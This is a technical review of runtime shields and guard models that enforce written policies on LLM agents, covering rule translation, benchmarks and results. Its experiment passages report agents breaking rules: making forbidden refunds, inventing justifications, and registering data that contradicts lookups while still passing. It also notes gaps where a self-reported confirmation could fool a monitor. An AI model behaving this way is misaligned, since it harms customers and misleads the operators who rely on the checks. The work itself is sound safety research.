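Anand and colleagues conclude that the process needs a strong model, and the Operations results support this. The Qwen3 agent succeeded about half as often with Claude Sonnet's specification as with Opus 5's, and the open-weight model Qwen3.8 did no better as a translator (11, 34 and 55 percent for the three agents). A bad translation may even be worse than none, but this is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the unshielded Qwen3 agent.

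The retail results fit the conclusion much less well. Gemma 4 scored between 32 and 35 percent with all three translators in the table, and 30 percent with a fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.5 wrote the best specification for Operations, but Llama 3.1 scored 9 percent with its retail specification. The other two agents did as well with that specification as with Opus 5's, whereas a simple mistranslation should have hurt all three. Perhaps the specification was correct but too demanding for the weakest agent. Task success measures translation quality only indirectly. The standard errors also cover only the variation between tasks, so a second attempt by the same translator might score quite differently.

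The back-and-forth between models may not be what makes the specifications good. The researchers also had Opus 5 write rules in AgentSpec, an existing rule language for agents, using both their own process and AgentSpec's simpler generator, which shows the model four or five of the benchmark's test cases for each domain. Across 16 combinations of domain and agent, the simpler generator's rules gave a higher Pass^5 in seven, the rules from the researchers' process gave a higher one in six, and three were tied. The task was harder for the researchers' process, though, because it used only the manual and the tool list.

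### Checking by hand

He and colleagues have a model write a first draft that includes the rules and a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before a call and what the call guarantees afterward. The researchers inspect the draft and write any missing formulas themselves. They then go through the rulebook clause by clause to confirm that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, provided a log of tool calls can show whether the rule was followed.

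This took "a few hours" for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for a collection of office and file-management tasks. Most of the time went into reading the policy and checking the model's output. At three hours per benchmark, a rulebook with 1,000 such rules would take about 90 hours, and probably more, because someone would also have to check how the rules interact. A bank could easily do that once, but it would have to repeat part of the work whenever the rulebook changed.

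The careful reading missed some errors. While auditing their experimental results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. A clause-by-clause check finds rules that have no formula, but it can easily miss a condition left out of a formula, as in the insurance clause.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present AGENT-C, a system that forces an agent's tool calls to obey rules about order and data. They wrote the formal retail rules by hand, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them from the policy text. The model's version differed from theirs and tended to include extra checks. With a small Qwen3 agent on the ordinary retail tasks, the two versions gave identical results, with no violations and 42.11 percent of tasks completed within the rules.

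This is encouraging, but it covers one agent on one rulebook. A perfect conformance score also means little if the specification being tested also defines what counts as a violation, since a system that enforces its own formulas will always conform to them. The completion rate is better evidence. It suggests that the extra checks didn't interfere with these tasks, although it can't reveal a missing rule that no customer in the benchmark tested.

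Hand-written formulas are also an imperfect standard. Under the retail policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this as

$$\textit{same\_method} \;\vee\; \textit{contains}(\textit{payment}, \text{"gift\_card"})$$

and call it a faithful translation. The word "existing" has disappeared. A request to send the refund to a gift card that isn't on the customer's account would satisfy the formula, because the card's identifier contains the right text. The refund would fail only if the payment tool itself checked who owned the card.

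An easy extra safeguard would be to have two different models translate each rule into a formula using the same propositions, then have a program search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. For LTL, this search is fully automatic. A person would then only have to judge a concrete case, such as an insured customer whose plans have changed, which is much easier than judging a formula. This check wouldn't catch a mistake that both models made.

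### Rules that can't be stated over tool calls

Some written rules cannot be translated into formal ones. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61 percent gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24 percent gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. In a benchmark for sales software, the agent must refuse to judge whether a lead is qualified in one task but answer an almost identical question in another, so no formula could satisfy both.

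Only seven benchmarks stated rules precisely enough to check. Hong and colleagues analyzed two of these: CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars, and τ²-Bench, by Barres and colleagues. They added MedAgentBench, a test for assistants that handle medical records, and generated a policy for it with language models. They set aside sentences that state no requirement for the agent, such as a description of what a user profile contains. For each requirement, they asked whether ordinary program code could enforce it. The last column counts the requirements that need only a check of the tool call against stored data. These counts were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

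| Benchmark | Statements | Requirements | Enforceable by code | By checking the call alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 16 |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 (48%) |

The difference between the last two columns comes mostly from changes to the software around the agent, such as a confirmation button the customer must press or a fixed template for certain messages. Only five of the 93 requirements need rules about order or where information flows, even though much of the research concerns temporal logic. One reason may be that Hong and colleagues put the checks inside the tools. If a cancellation tool looks up the flights when the agent calls it, the agent doesn't need a separate rule to check them first. This also avoids the Wednesday cancellation problem.

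It is uncertain how far the 74 percent would carry over to a real company. The two rulebooks written by people score higher, at 59 of 69 requirements, but they are benchmark rulebooks from the small minority precise enough to analyze. The medical policy scores lowest, even though much of it was generated from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules. Programmers may also lack the expertise to write a check for an enforceable requirement. The researchers wrote none for ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they didn't know, for example, which dosage units suit which drug.

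The requirements that code can't enforce fall into four groups in the study. The first concerns tone, and would include "be courteous". The second forbids the agent to make things up. The third prescribes the steps of a conversation, such as asking who the customer is before asking about the trip. LTL handles steps well when they are tool calls, so whether a rule falls into this group depends partly on what the shield can observe. The fourth requires common sense. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

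Hong and colleagues suggest that a designer could reword such a rule, for example by blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The new rule is easy to enforce, but it differs from the original because it would block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like something back for the delay." A looser version that accepted the word anywhere in a message would allow compensation after "I don't want compensation, I just want a seat."

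A labeler offers another way to handle vague words. In Anand and colleagues' travel manual, business class requires an urgent reason and no available economy seat. The formal rule requires only that the proposition *business_allowed* be true for a business-class booking. The labeler takes the urgent reason only from the traveler's opening request, which matters because unshielded agents often invented one when the booking tool prompted for it. The formula is exact and a program can enforce it, but a language model still decides whether "my manager would like me there by noon" is urgent. The company could reduce the model's discretion by listing the reasons that count.

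## Experiments with symbolic shields on tool-using agents

Researchers have tested several symbolic shields on complete tasks in which a language model chose the actions. Most of these shields take their facts from sources that need little interpretation, such as tool-call arguments, a database or a simulator. Many of the published scores are perfect or nearly perfect. Whether a shield would score as well with an agent that works from emails depends on which facts the rules used and what the researchers counted as a violation.

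### Checking one action at a time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, presented a small language for rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. If they all return true, the program carries out the enforcement, which can be stopping the agent, asking a person for approval, running a fixed action or telling the language model to reconsider. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule makes the agent ask for confirmation if the recipient isn't a family member.

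The airline clause would need only a few lines in AgentSpec, with `cancel_reservation` as the trigger, *flown* as the check and "stop" as the enforcement. But AgentSpec doesn't work backward from violations as a classical shield does, so someone would have to notice that the overnight `queue` tool is dangerous and write a separate rule for it. Someone would also have to write the function that decides whether *flown* is true.

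The first test used an agent that writes and runs code. It received 750 risky requests in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories, the agent never wrote the bug that the request asked for. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

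The "state" in this test is the text of the program. One rule flags a program that fetches a web address outside an approved list and prints the result. Wang and colleagues note that tracking how data moves through the program would make such checks more accurate. The test contained only risky requests, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The household test did include safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, a robot agent carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A single rule handled 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects such as houseplants. The robot's plan names its targets ("find laptop", then "pour"), so applying the rule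 only requires looking up the target in the list.

In AgentSpec's driving test, the vehicle obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios, such as entering an intersection on a red light. The driving software supplied facts such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers took the scenarios and the rules from earlier work on repairing the vehicle's behavior. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can enforce these rules, but not that the rules would cover new situations.

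The researchers had written the rules for code and household tasks by hand from descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they flagged 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot, the paper reports a recall of 71 percent, which would mean the rules missed 29 percent of hazards, but elsewhere it gives the share caught as 95.6 percent. Some rules were too broad. The model turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids where the result would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Other rules were too narrow, such as a stove rule that didn't cover a kettle full of wine.

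### Enforcing rules while the model writes the call

AGENT-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, takes the state from a log of every call, with its arguments and result, and from read-only functions written by the tools' developers. These functions look up facts in the database just before a call runs. One checks whether a refund would go to the payment method used for the order. A similar function for *flown* would detect that a customer had boarded since the agent last checked, if the database was up to date.

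The rules use words such as "before" and "after". One says that before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up a customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that customer. A program translates the rules and the log into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which finds values that make all the formulas true or shows that none exist. If $\tau$ describes the log with the proposed call added, and $\Psi$ describes the rules, the call is allowed when

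$$\tau \wedge \Psi \ \text{ is satisfiable}$$

AGENT-C allows a call if the run can still continue in some way that obeys every rule. This is a weaker test than the classical one, because the solver may choose the results of future tool calls as well as the agent's actions. Suppose an agent must release every seat it holds, and releasing a seat requires a code that a lookup tool sometimes fails to return. AGENT-C would allow the agent to hold a seat because the lookup might succeed, while a classical shield would block the hold because the lookup might fail. The two tests agree for rules that only forbid calls or require one call to come before another, because the agent can always comply by not making the restricted call.

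If a call fails the test and the model is open-weight, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model write another from the same point. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so AGENT-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. After a set number of failures, AGENT-C records an error that the model can read. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complies with the rules before a call that AGENT-C lets through, it still complies afterward.

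The evaluation of AGENT-C used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, plus 17 new adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a simulated customer pursues something the rules forbid. In a standard retail task, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With AGENT-C, it refused and transferred the customer to a human.

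The table shows conformance (the percentage of runs that broke no formal rule) and utility (the percentage of tasks completed within the rules).

| Agent | Conformance, no shield | Conformance, AGENT-C | Utility, no shield | Utility, AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

For open-weight agents, conformance averaged 37.8 percent without a shield, 73.8 percent with the guard model DynaGuard, 82.3 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with AGENT-C. On retail tasks, the utility of Qwen3-32B was 25.5 percent without a shield, 9.6 percent with DynaGuard, 37.4 percent with AgentSpec and 53.3 percent with AGENT-C. A task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure, so utility can rise without the agent finishing more tasks. Some of the gain may come from tasks where the agent already reached the right result but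 skipped a required step.

### What 100 percent conformance covers

AGENT-C enforces the same formal rules that define a violation, so a score of 100 percent mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The score covers recorded tool calls and facts in the database, but not facts that appear only in the conversation.

The customer's consent to a booking change is one such fact, since the database has no record of it. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`. Its name suggests that the agent calls it once the customer has agreed. If so, the log contains only the agent's report that the customer agreed. An agent that mistook "Yes, but what would it cost?" for consent could call the tool, change the booking and still count as fully conformant.

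The rule about customer identity has a similar gap. It accepts any successful email lookup, whether the customer supplied the address or the agent found it elsewhere. In the adversarial tests, AGENT-C's harm score was zero, while unshielded Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in more than 20 percent of the retail attacks. But these tests have the same limitation. The researchers defined harm by a list of malicious tool calls for each attack, so an agent that only promised a forbidden refund in a message would have been counted as harmless.

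A benchmark can also overlook errors in tool calls. Anand and colleagues found such a flaw in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, while testing their shield, MENTOR. In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, the agent has to look up facts such as whether a patient's insurance is valid, then send the results to a tool called `registerPatient`. The benchmark's simulated version of this tool ignores what the agent sends and returns the correct answer from storage. Because scoring uses only the tools' outputs, an agent could report expired insurance as valid and still pass.

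The researchers ran 35 tasks five times each and examined the runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. Of these, 68 percent of unshielded Qwen3's runs and 48 percent of unshielded Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the lookups. With MENTOR's feedback shield, none did, because one of its rules compares the registration's arguments with the lookup results.

This flaw was relatively easy to find because both the correct and the wrong values were in the log. But if an agent misreads an email, the log may contain only a well-formed call with plausible arguments. To detect the error, a scorer would need to interpret the email reliably itself.

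### A shield that also proposes the next step

MENTOR blocks calls and also suggests what the agent should do next. Anand and colleagues consider the suggestions necessary because a manual contains duties as well as prohibitions, and an agent told only that a call is forbidden may never find the right one.

As in the classical method, a program turns the rules into a game between the agent and its environment. Each position in the game graph records the requirements the rest of the run must still satisfy, so histories with the same remaining requirements lead to the same position. At each position, the program marks unsafe calls, as a classical shield would, and also marks calls as progressing if they bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

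In the travel example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. Before the distance check, the booking calls and `done` are unsafe, and `check_distance` is progressing. If the check returns 700 km, booking a flight becomes progressing, but `done` remains unsafe until a booking succeeds. Checking the distance again would be safe but achieve nothing, so the shield would let the call run and attach a reminder that the booking is still due.

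The graph restricts only which tools the agent can call, so a solver checks the arguments. Here, the employee hasn't given an urgent reason for business class, so the solver rejects `class=business` even though the graph permits a flight booking. The solver then searches for arguments that satisfy all the constraints, and the shield suggests the same flight in economy.

The labeler supplies the facts that appear only in text, which here are the request details and the distance. In the one run where an agent using MENTOR invented an urgent reason, the shield blocked the booking because the employee's request contained no such reason.

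MENTOR comes in two versions. The prompt shield only sends the agent written feedback, while the token shield also changes the probabilities from which the model draws the next token. If $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$, its new weight is

$$w(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \text{ leads only to unsafe calls} \\ p(t) + \eta\, b_t & \text{if } t \text{ continues a progressing call} \\ p(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

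and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. (For arguments, it masks only a token that would complete a value known to be unsafe.) The experiments used $\eta = 0.5$. The counter $b_t$ starts at 1 and grows at each step in which the agent doesn't make the progressing call.

The boost can change the agent's behavior substantially. Suppose the first token of a progressing call has probability 0.1 and safe alternatives share the remaining 0.9. The boost raises the probability of that token to $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$. If the agent chooses something else and the counter rises to 2, the same starting probabilities give $1.1/2 = 0.55$. The token shield therefore increasingly determines which safe action the agent takes, while a classical shield leaves that choice to the agent.

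On the benchmark MANTRA, agents could make 40 calls per task, but MENTOR's shield stopped blocking `done` after 25. An agent that made no progress could therefore end the task with a duty unfulfilled.

### Results on MANTRA and AgentOrca

The same four researchers had built MANTRA, which contains the Operations, Sneaky Sasquatch and retail tasks from their labeler and translator comparisons, plus airline tasks. Another group built AgentOrca, which supplied the bank and healthcare tasks. Each cell in the table shows Pass^5 in percent without a shield, with the prompt shield and with the token shield. GPT-4.1 did the labeling. Standard errors are at most 8 points.

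| Domain | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 / 21 / 38 | 45 / 64 / 55 | 60 / 70 / 66 | 51 / 77 / 57 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 21 / 9 / 42 | 33 / 77 / 37 | 53 / 65 / 58 | 23 / 79 / 65 |
| Retail | 5 / 18 / 30 | 11 / 26 / 40 | 21 / 39 / 18 | 16 / 25 / 25 |
| Airline | 20 / 36 / 57 | 36 / 57 / 61 | 52 / 64 / 55 | 34 / 66 / 50 |
| Bank | 0 / 76 / 43 | 37 / 80 / 63 | 82 / 90 / 84 | 33 / 80 / 67 |
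| Healthcare | 0 / 85 / 59 | 23 / 92 / 79 | 87 / 92 / 90 | 15 / 82 / 74 |

Both versions raised the score in 23 of the 24 combinations. The paper's figures for unshielded agents are inconsistent, which makes small differences unreliable, but many of the gains are too large for that inconsistency to explain. The AgentOrca results are especially useful because the shield's designers didn't write the tasks. On those tasks, Llama 3.1 went from never succeeding five times in a row on any task to doing so on 76 percent of the bank tasks and 85 percent of the healthcare tasks.

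Stronger agents gained less. Qwen3.6 improved by only 8 points in the bank domain and 5 in healthcare. Two commercial agents also improved on MANTRA, GPT-5.4 mini by 14 to 27 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 3 to 14, depending on the domain. All of these agents are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might need less help on such tasks.

The small Qwen3 model with the prompt shield matched or beat both commercial agents without one in all four MANTRA domains. Its margin over the better commercial agent was 19 points in Sneaky Sasquatch and at most 3 points in the other three domains.

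On MANTRA, Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three existing systems. AgentSpec used rules from MENTOR's translation process and labeled text with keywords and fixed patterns. In Progent, a language model writes constraints on the agent's calls during the run, and a program enforces them. In DynaGuard, a guard model judges each call directly. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate, in percent, across the same four open-weight agents.

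| Shield | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| AgentSpec | 65 | 48 | 39 | 51 |
| Progent | 58 | 48 | 34 | 46 |
| DynaGuard | 36 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
| MENTOR, prompt | 76 | 72 | 48 | 65 |
| MENTOR, token | 69 | 70 | 49 | 63 |

The differences are also clear over repeated attempts. With Gemma 4 in Operations, Pass^5 was 51 percent without a shield, 62 percent with AgentSpec, 47 percent with Progent, 28 percent with DynaGuard and 77 percent with MENTOR's prompt shield. In retail, it was 16 percent without a shield, 19 percent with either AgentSpec or DynaGuard, 21 percent with Progent and 25 percent with MENTOR.

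AgentSpec was MENTOR's closest competitor. On single attempts by Qwen3.6, it beat MENTOR's prompt shield by 84 to 79 percent in Operations and by 51 to 49 percent in retail. In another comparison, on slightly fewer tasks, AgentSpec rules from the same translation process raised Pass^5 above the unshielded level in five of 16 combinations of domain and agent, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in four, while MENTOR raised it in all 16.

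This comparison doesn't isolate the value of suggesting a next step, because MENTOR also tracks duties and uses a language model as its labeler, whereas AgentSpec had only keywords and patterns. An experiment that gave both systems the same labels, and then removed only MENTOR's suggestions, would separate these effects.

### Why blocking was often not enough

From the logs, guidance appears to explain at least part of the difference. In one MANTRA task, a user with no urgent reason requests business class on a short flight, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent booked nothing.

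DynaGuard caused a more extreme failure in an airline task. It blocked 50 calls in a row by Gemma 4, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated every action as requiring the user's confirmation. Its call history included only calls that had run, so it couldn't detect that the agent was repeating blocked calls.

Progent failed for a different reason. In the business-class task, its constraints checked only that the travel class was one of the three valid options, so they allowed business class. Its constraints also couldn't refer to earlier calls. In Operations, an agent may install software only after certain checks, so the installation call should change from blocked to allowed during the task. The language model that updated Progent's constraints was supposed to make this change. Across all runs in the domain, a call went from blocked to allowed only once.

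Some agents also ignored MENTOR's advice. In a Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to hand over milk without first checking the inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested the inventory check, but the agent repeated the blocked call and tried others until the run ended with the patient untreated. The token shield prevented the agent from writing the forbidden call and boosted the inventory check. The agent then found cheese and gave it to the patient.

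The same pattern holds in every MANTRA domain in the first results table, where Llama 3.1 did better with the token shield and the stronger Qwen3.6 did better with the prompt shield. The token shield also needs a separate implementation for each format of tool call.

Guidance can turn a labeling error into a wrong action that goes unnoticed. If a labeler misses an employee's urgent reason for flying business class, a shield that only blocks will prevent the booking, and someone may notice that the task is unfinished. MENTOR would instead suggest economy, and the agent might book the wrong ticket and report success. The token shield would make this outcome more likely.

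### Cost and delay

AgentSpec evaluated its symbolic predicates in less than 3 milliseconds on average, while complete runs took about 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the household robot. Progent added much more time, between 11 and 44 seconds per call, depending on the agent and domain. For MENTOR, Anand and colleagues translated the manuals using a Claude subscription that cost $100 a month, and labeling cost about one cent more per task.

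MENTOR's delay per call was much smaller, but its agents often made more calls. In retail, Gemma 4 proposed an average of 2.6 calls per task without a shield, 5.2 with the prompt shield and 9.1 with the token shield. Multiplying by the average time per call gives roughly 2, 5 and 12 seconds per task. Some of the extra calls were probably steps that the unshielded agent had wrongly skipped.

### Predicting violations three steps ahead

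Alamdari and colleagues tried to steer agents away from rule violations. They used simplified truck-loading tasks, cooking tasks in TextWorld and a paint-mixing task in ScienceWorld. The agents saw the rules at every step but sometimes broke them. One ScienceWorld rule required an agent that opened a door to go through it on the next step.

At each step, the monitor had the agent's model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long, and checked them against the rules. The share that contained a violation served as an estimate of the risk. When the risk exceeded a threshold, the monitor applied one of three interventions:

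- **Resampling** generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Prompting** added a plain-English statement of the endangered rule to the model's input and told the model to comply.
- **Substitution** took the next action from a copy of the model that had instructions to follow the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

None of these interventions guarantees safety, because all five candidates might break a rule and a model can fail to follow a reminder. A classical shield's lookahead covers everything the environment might do. The prediction here uses sampled continuations that contain no new observations, so it shows what the agent might do if it received no reply. This is adequate for the door rule, which concerns only the agent's own actions, but would be less useful for predicting whether a customer will board before an overnight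 cancellation.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance, though the size of the reduction varied. This consistency is encouraging but somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because each combination had three chances to show an improvement. Even if the interventions had no effect, at least one of the three would look better than the baseline by chance about 75 percent of the time.

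Alamdari and colleagues used perfect labels to count violations, as in their auditing tests. They don't say whether the monitor that predicted violations and intervened also used perfect labels or used labels from a language model, so it is unclear how much these experiments tested the reading of text. This may matter little in ScienceWorld, where most of the rules concern actions that the agent names explicitly and language models made few labeling errors. In the truck domain, language models got about a fifth of the labels wrong, so perfect labels could have made the interventions look considerably more effective than they would be in practice.

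## Experiments with learned shields and guard models

A learned shield judges actions with a trained model instead of explicit rules. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) contains an early example for agents that act through text. It uses 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and reads what happens next. Over six months, students went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked every point where the player can do something morally significant. They rated each harmful act from 1 to 3, so that murder counts for more than theft.

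In each game, one language model proposed commands, and the agent estimated how many points each would eventually bring. The shield was a second language model, trained on short descriptions of good and bad behavior. It received each command as a sentence, such as "I take the lamp.", and returned a score for how immoral the act was. The agent then chose by an adjusted estimate:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

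Here $Q(c,a)$ is the estimated value of command $a$ in context $c$, and $f(a)$ is the immorality score. The last factor is 1 if $f(a)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\gamma$ was 10, which effectively banned commands that scored above the threshold.

Average harm per session, measured as the sum of the ratings, fell 39 percent, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper also mentions a 64 percent reduction, but its tables contradict that figure. The agents' progress hardly changed, falling from 3.68 to 3.64 percent of the available points. Harm rose in three of the games, and about half of the total reduction came from two others, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*.

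When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with the students' annotations, harm fell to 0.13, so most of the harm that got past the shield came from wrong verdicts. One reason may be that the score $f(a)$ depends only on the command and ignores the state, so "I take the wallet." gets the same score whether the wallet belongs to the player or to a stranger.

### Turning written rules into checks

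Later systems give the model both the situation and the rules. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a safety request into a plan and the plan into program code, which then checks the agent's action. Examples from earlier tasks guide both steps. GuardAgent's verdicts were right more than 98 percent of the time on a test of access rules for healthcare agents and 83 percent of the time on a test of rules for web agents. The code runs deterministically, but the model writes it while the agent is working, so a mistranslated rule can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

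*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does more of the translation in advance. It uses GPT-4o to extract policies from documents such as the handbook of the software company GitLab and to write each one as an LTL rule. The model then goes over the rules repeatedly, splitting vague ones and merging duplicates. Experts can correct the result, but this is optional. A program groups the rules by the action they restrict, so checking a proposed deletion requires only the group for deletions. Each group forms a probabilistic rule circuit, in which every rule has a weight learned from labeled examples.

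One of the GitLab rules protects confidential data:

$$(\textit{confidential} \wedge \neg\,\textit{authorized}) \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{delete}$$

Suppose a user writes "clean up the old customer exports" and the agent tries to delete a folder. ShieldAgent first works out from the agent's output that *delete* is true and retrieves the circuit for deletions. A language model then plans how to settle the other two propositions, for instance by searching the conversation for an authorization and checking whether the folder holds confidential data. Chen and colleagues trained two small models to handle the searches and the yes-or-no questions. The language model then writes code to check the rule. If the small models found that the data is confidential and that "clean up" doesn't authorize a deletion, the code reports a violation.

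The verdict, however, depends on a probability. ShieldAgent compares two versions of the situation, one in which the agent deletes the folder and one in which it doesn't. The probability of a version $\mu$ depends on the weights $\theta_r$ of the rules it satisfies:

$$P(\mu) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\,\mathbf{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies } r]\Big)$$

where $Z$ scales the probabilities. Imagine that this is the only rule in the circuit and that its weight is 2. Deleting breaks the rule and gets $e^0 = 1$, while not deleting satisfies it and gets $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action if the first number minus the second is at least a threshold $\epsilon$ that the user sets. The difference here is −0.76, so a threshold of −0.1 blocks the deletion. If the model had read "clean up" as an authorization, both versions would have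 satisfied the rule, the difference would have been zero, and the deletion would have gone through.

With a weight of 0.1 instead of 2, the difference would be only −0.05, and the deletion would go through even though the check had found a violation. Chen and colleagues use weights because some of the extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing every rule strictly could cause many false alarms. As a result, an action that breaks a correct rule isn't always blocked.

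ShieldAgent also stores rules that connect facts, such as "private data counts as red data" (a GitLab category), to make up for misread propositions. In the published formula, though, a rule that doesn't mention the action multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger.

Nearly every step before the final calculation depends on a model's interpretation. Models extract the rules, identify the action, plan the checks, decide which propositions are true and write the checking code. A program can reliably run that code and compute the probability, but neither step would reveal that a model had misunderstood "clean up".

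### What ShieldAgent's scores measure

To test ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,110 recorded runs in six web environments, including a shop, a discussion forum and GitLab. Half the runs comply with all policies. In the other half, one of two attacks made the agent break at least one policy. The table averages the results over both attacks. "Direct prompt" means GPT-4o received the whole policy and gave one verdict, and "rule by rule" means it checked each rule separately.

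| Method | Accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | Violated rules named (%) | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 74.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 81.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 | 29 | 78 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1 | 12.5 | 63.0 | 14 | 61 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 90.1 | 10 | 32 |

The paper's reported recall of 90.1 percent is the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught. If the runs tested for each attack were half safe and half unsafe, as in the whole collection, the accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it caught about 87 percent of unsafe runs. The reported savings of 64.7 percent in queries and 58.2 percent in time are relative to checking rule by rule. ShieldAgent used ten times as many queries as a single direct prompt and took five times as long.

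In another experiment, ShieldAgent checked each step while the agent worked and gave it feedback. The share of completed tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent on GitLab and from 67.9 to 80.5 percent on a map website. With the shield, GitLab had the lowest share of the six environments and the map website the highest, so the agent still broke a policy in between a fifth and a half of completed tasks, depending on the environment.

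According to the caption of the paper's results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, the figures "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, with no reason given. A change of 0.1 doesn't affect any conclusion, but published measurements shouldn't contain deliberate changes, so the paper's numbers call for caution.

### Learning to see trouble coming

A classical shield uses a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions. No such model exists for a help desk, so two groups have tried to learn these predictions from experience.

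*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's runs, reduces each step to a set of yes-or-no facts, and counts how often one set follows another. The counts yield a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state given the current one. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The stove came on in the step after "stove off, robot in kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17 percent. ProbGuard uses such numbers to compute the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

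ProbGuard can be applied to the tool that puts a booking on an overnight cancellation list. Suppose the airline has recorded 50 steps that began with an unflown booking on the list. In 30 the booking stayed there, in 18 the program cancelled it, and in 2 the customer boarded first. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition, giving 31, 19 and 3, so that an event missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. Waiting only postpones the outcome, so the probability of staying safe is $19/(19+3)$, or about 86 percent. This is below a threshold of $\theta = 0.9$, so ProbGuard would intervene.

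By then, however, the booking is locked and the agent can do nothing. ProbGuard evaluates the current state, not the proposed action, and its chain describes what the agent usually does next. Before the agent used the tool, the estimate would have reflected only how often the agent had used it in the past. An agent that rarely queues bookings would have looked safe even when it was about to queue one. A shield for this tool would need a separate estimate for each action.

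The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to predicted risk | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

A warning prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and cost far fewer completed tasks than stopping the agent at the same threshold.

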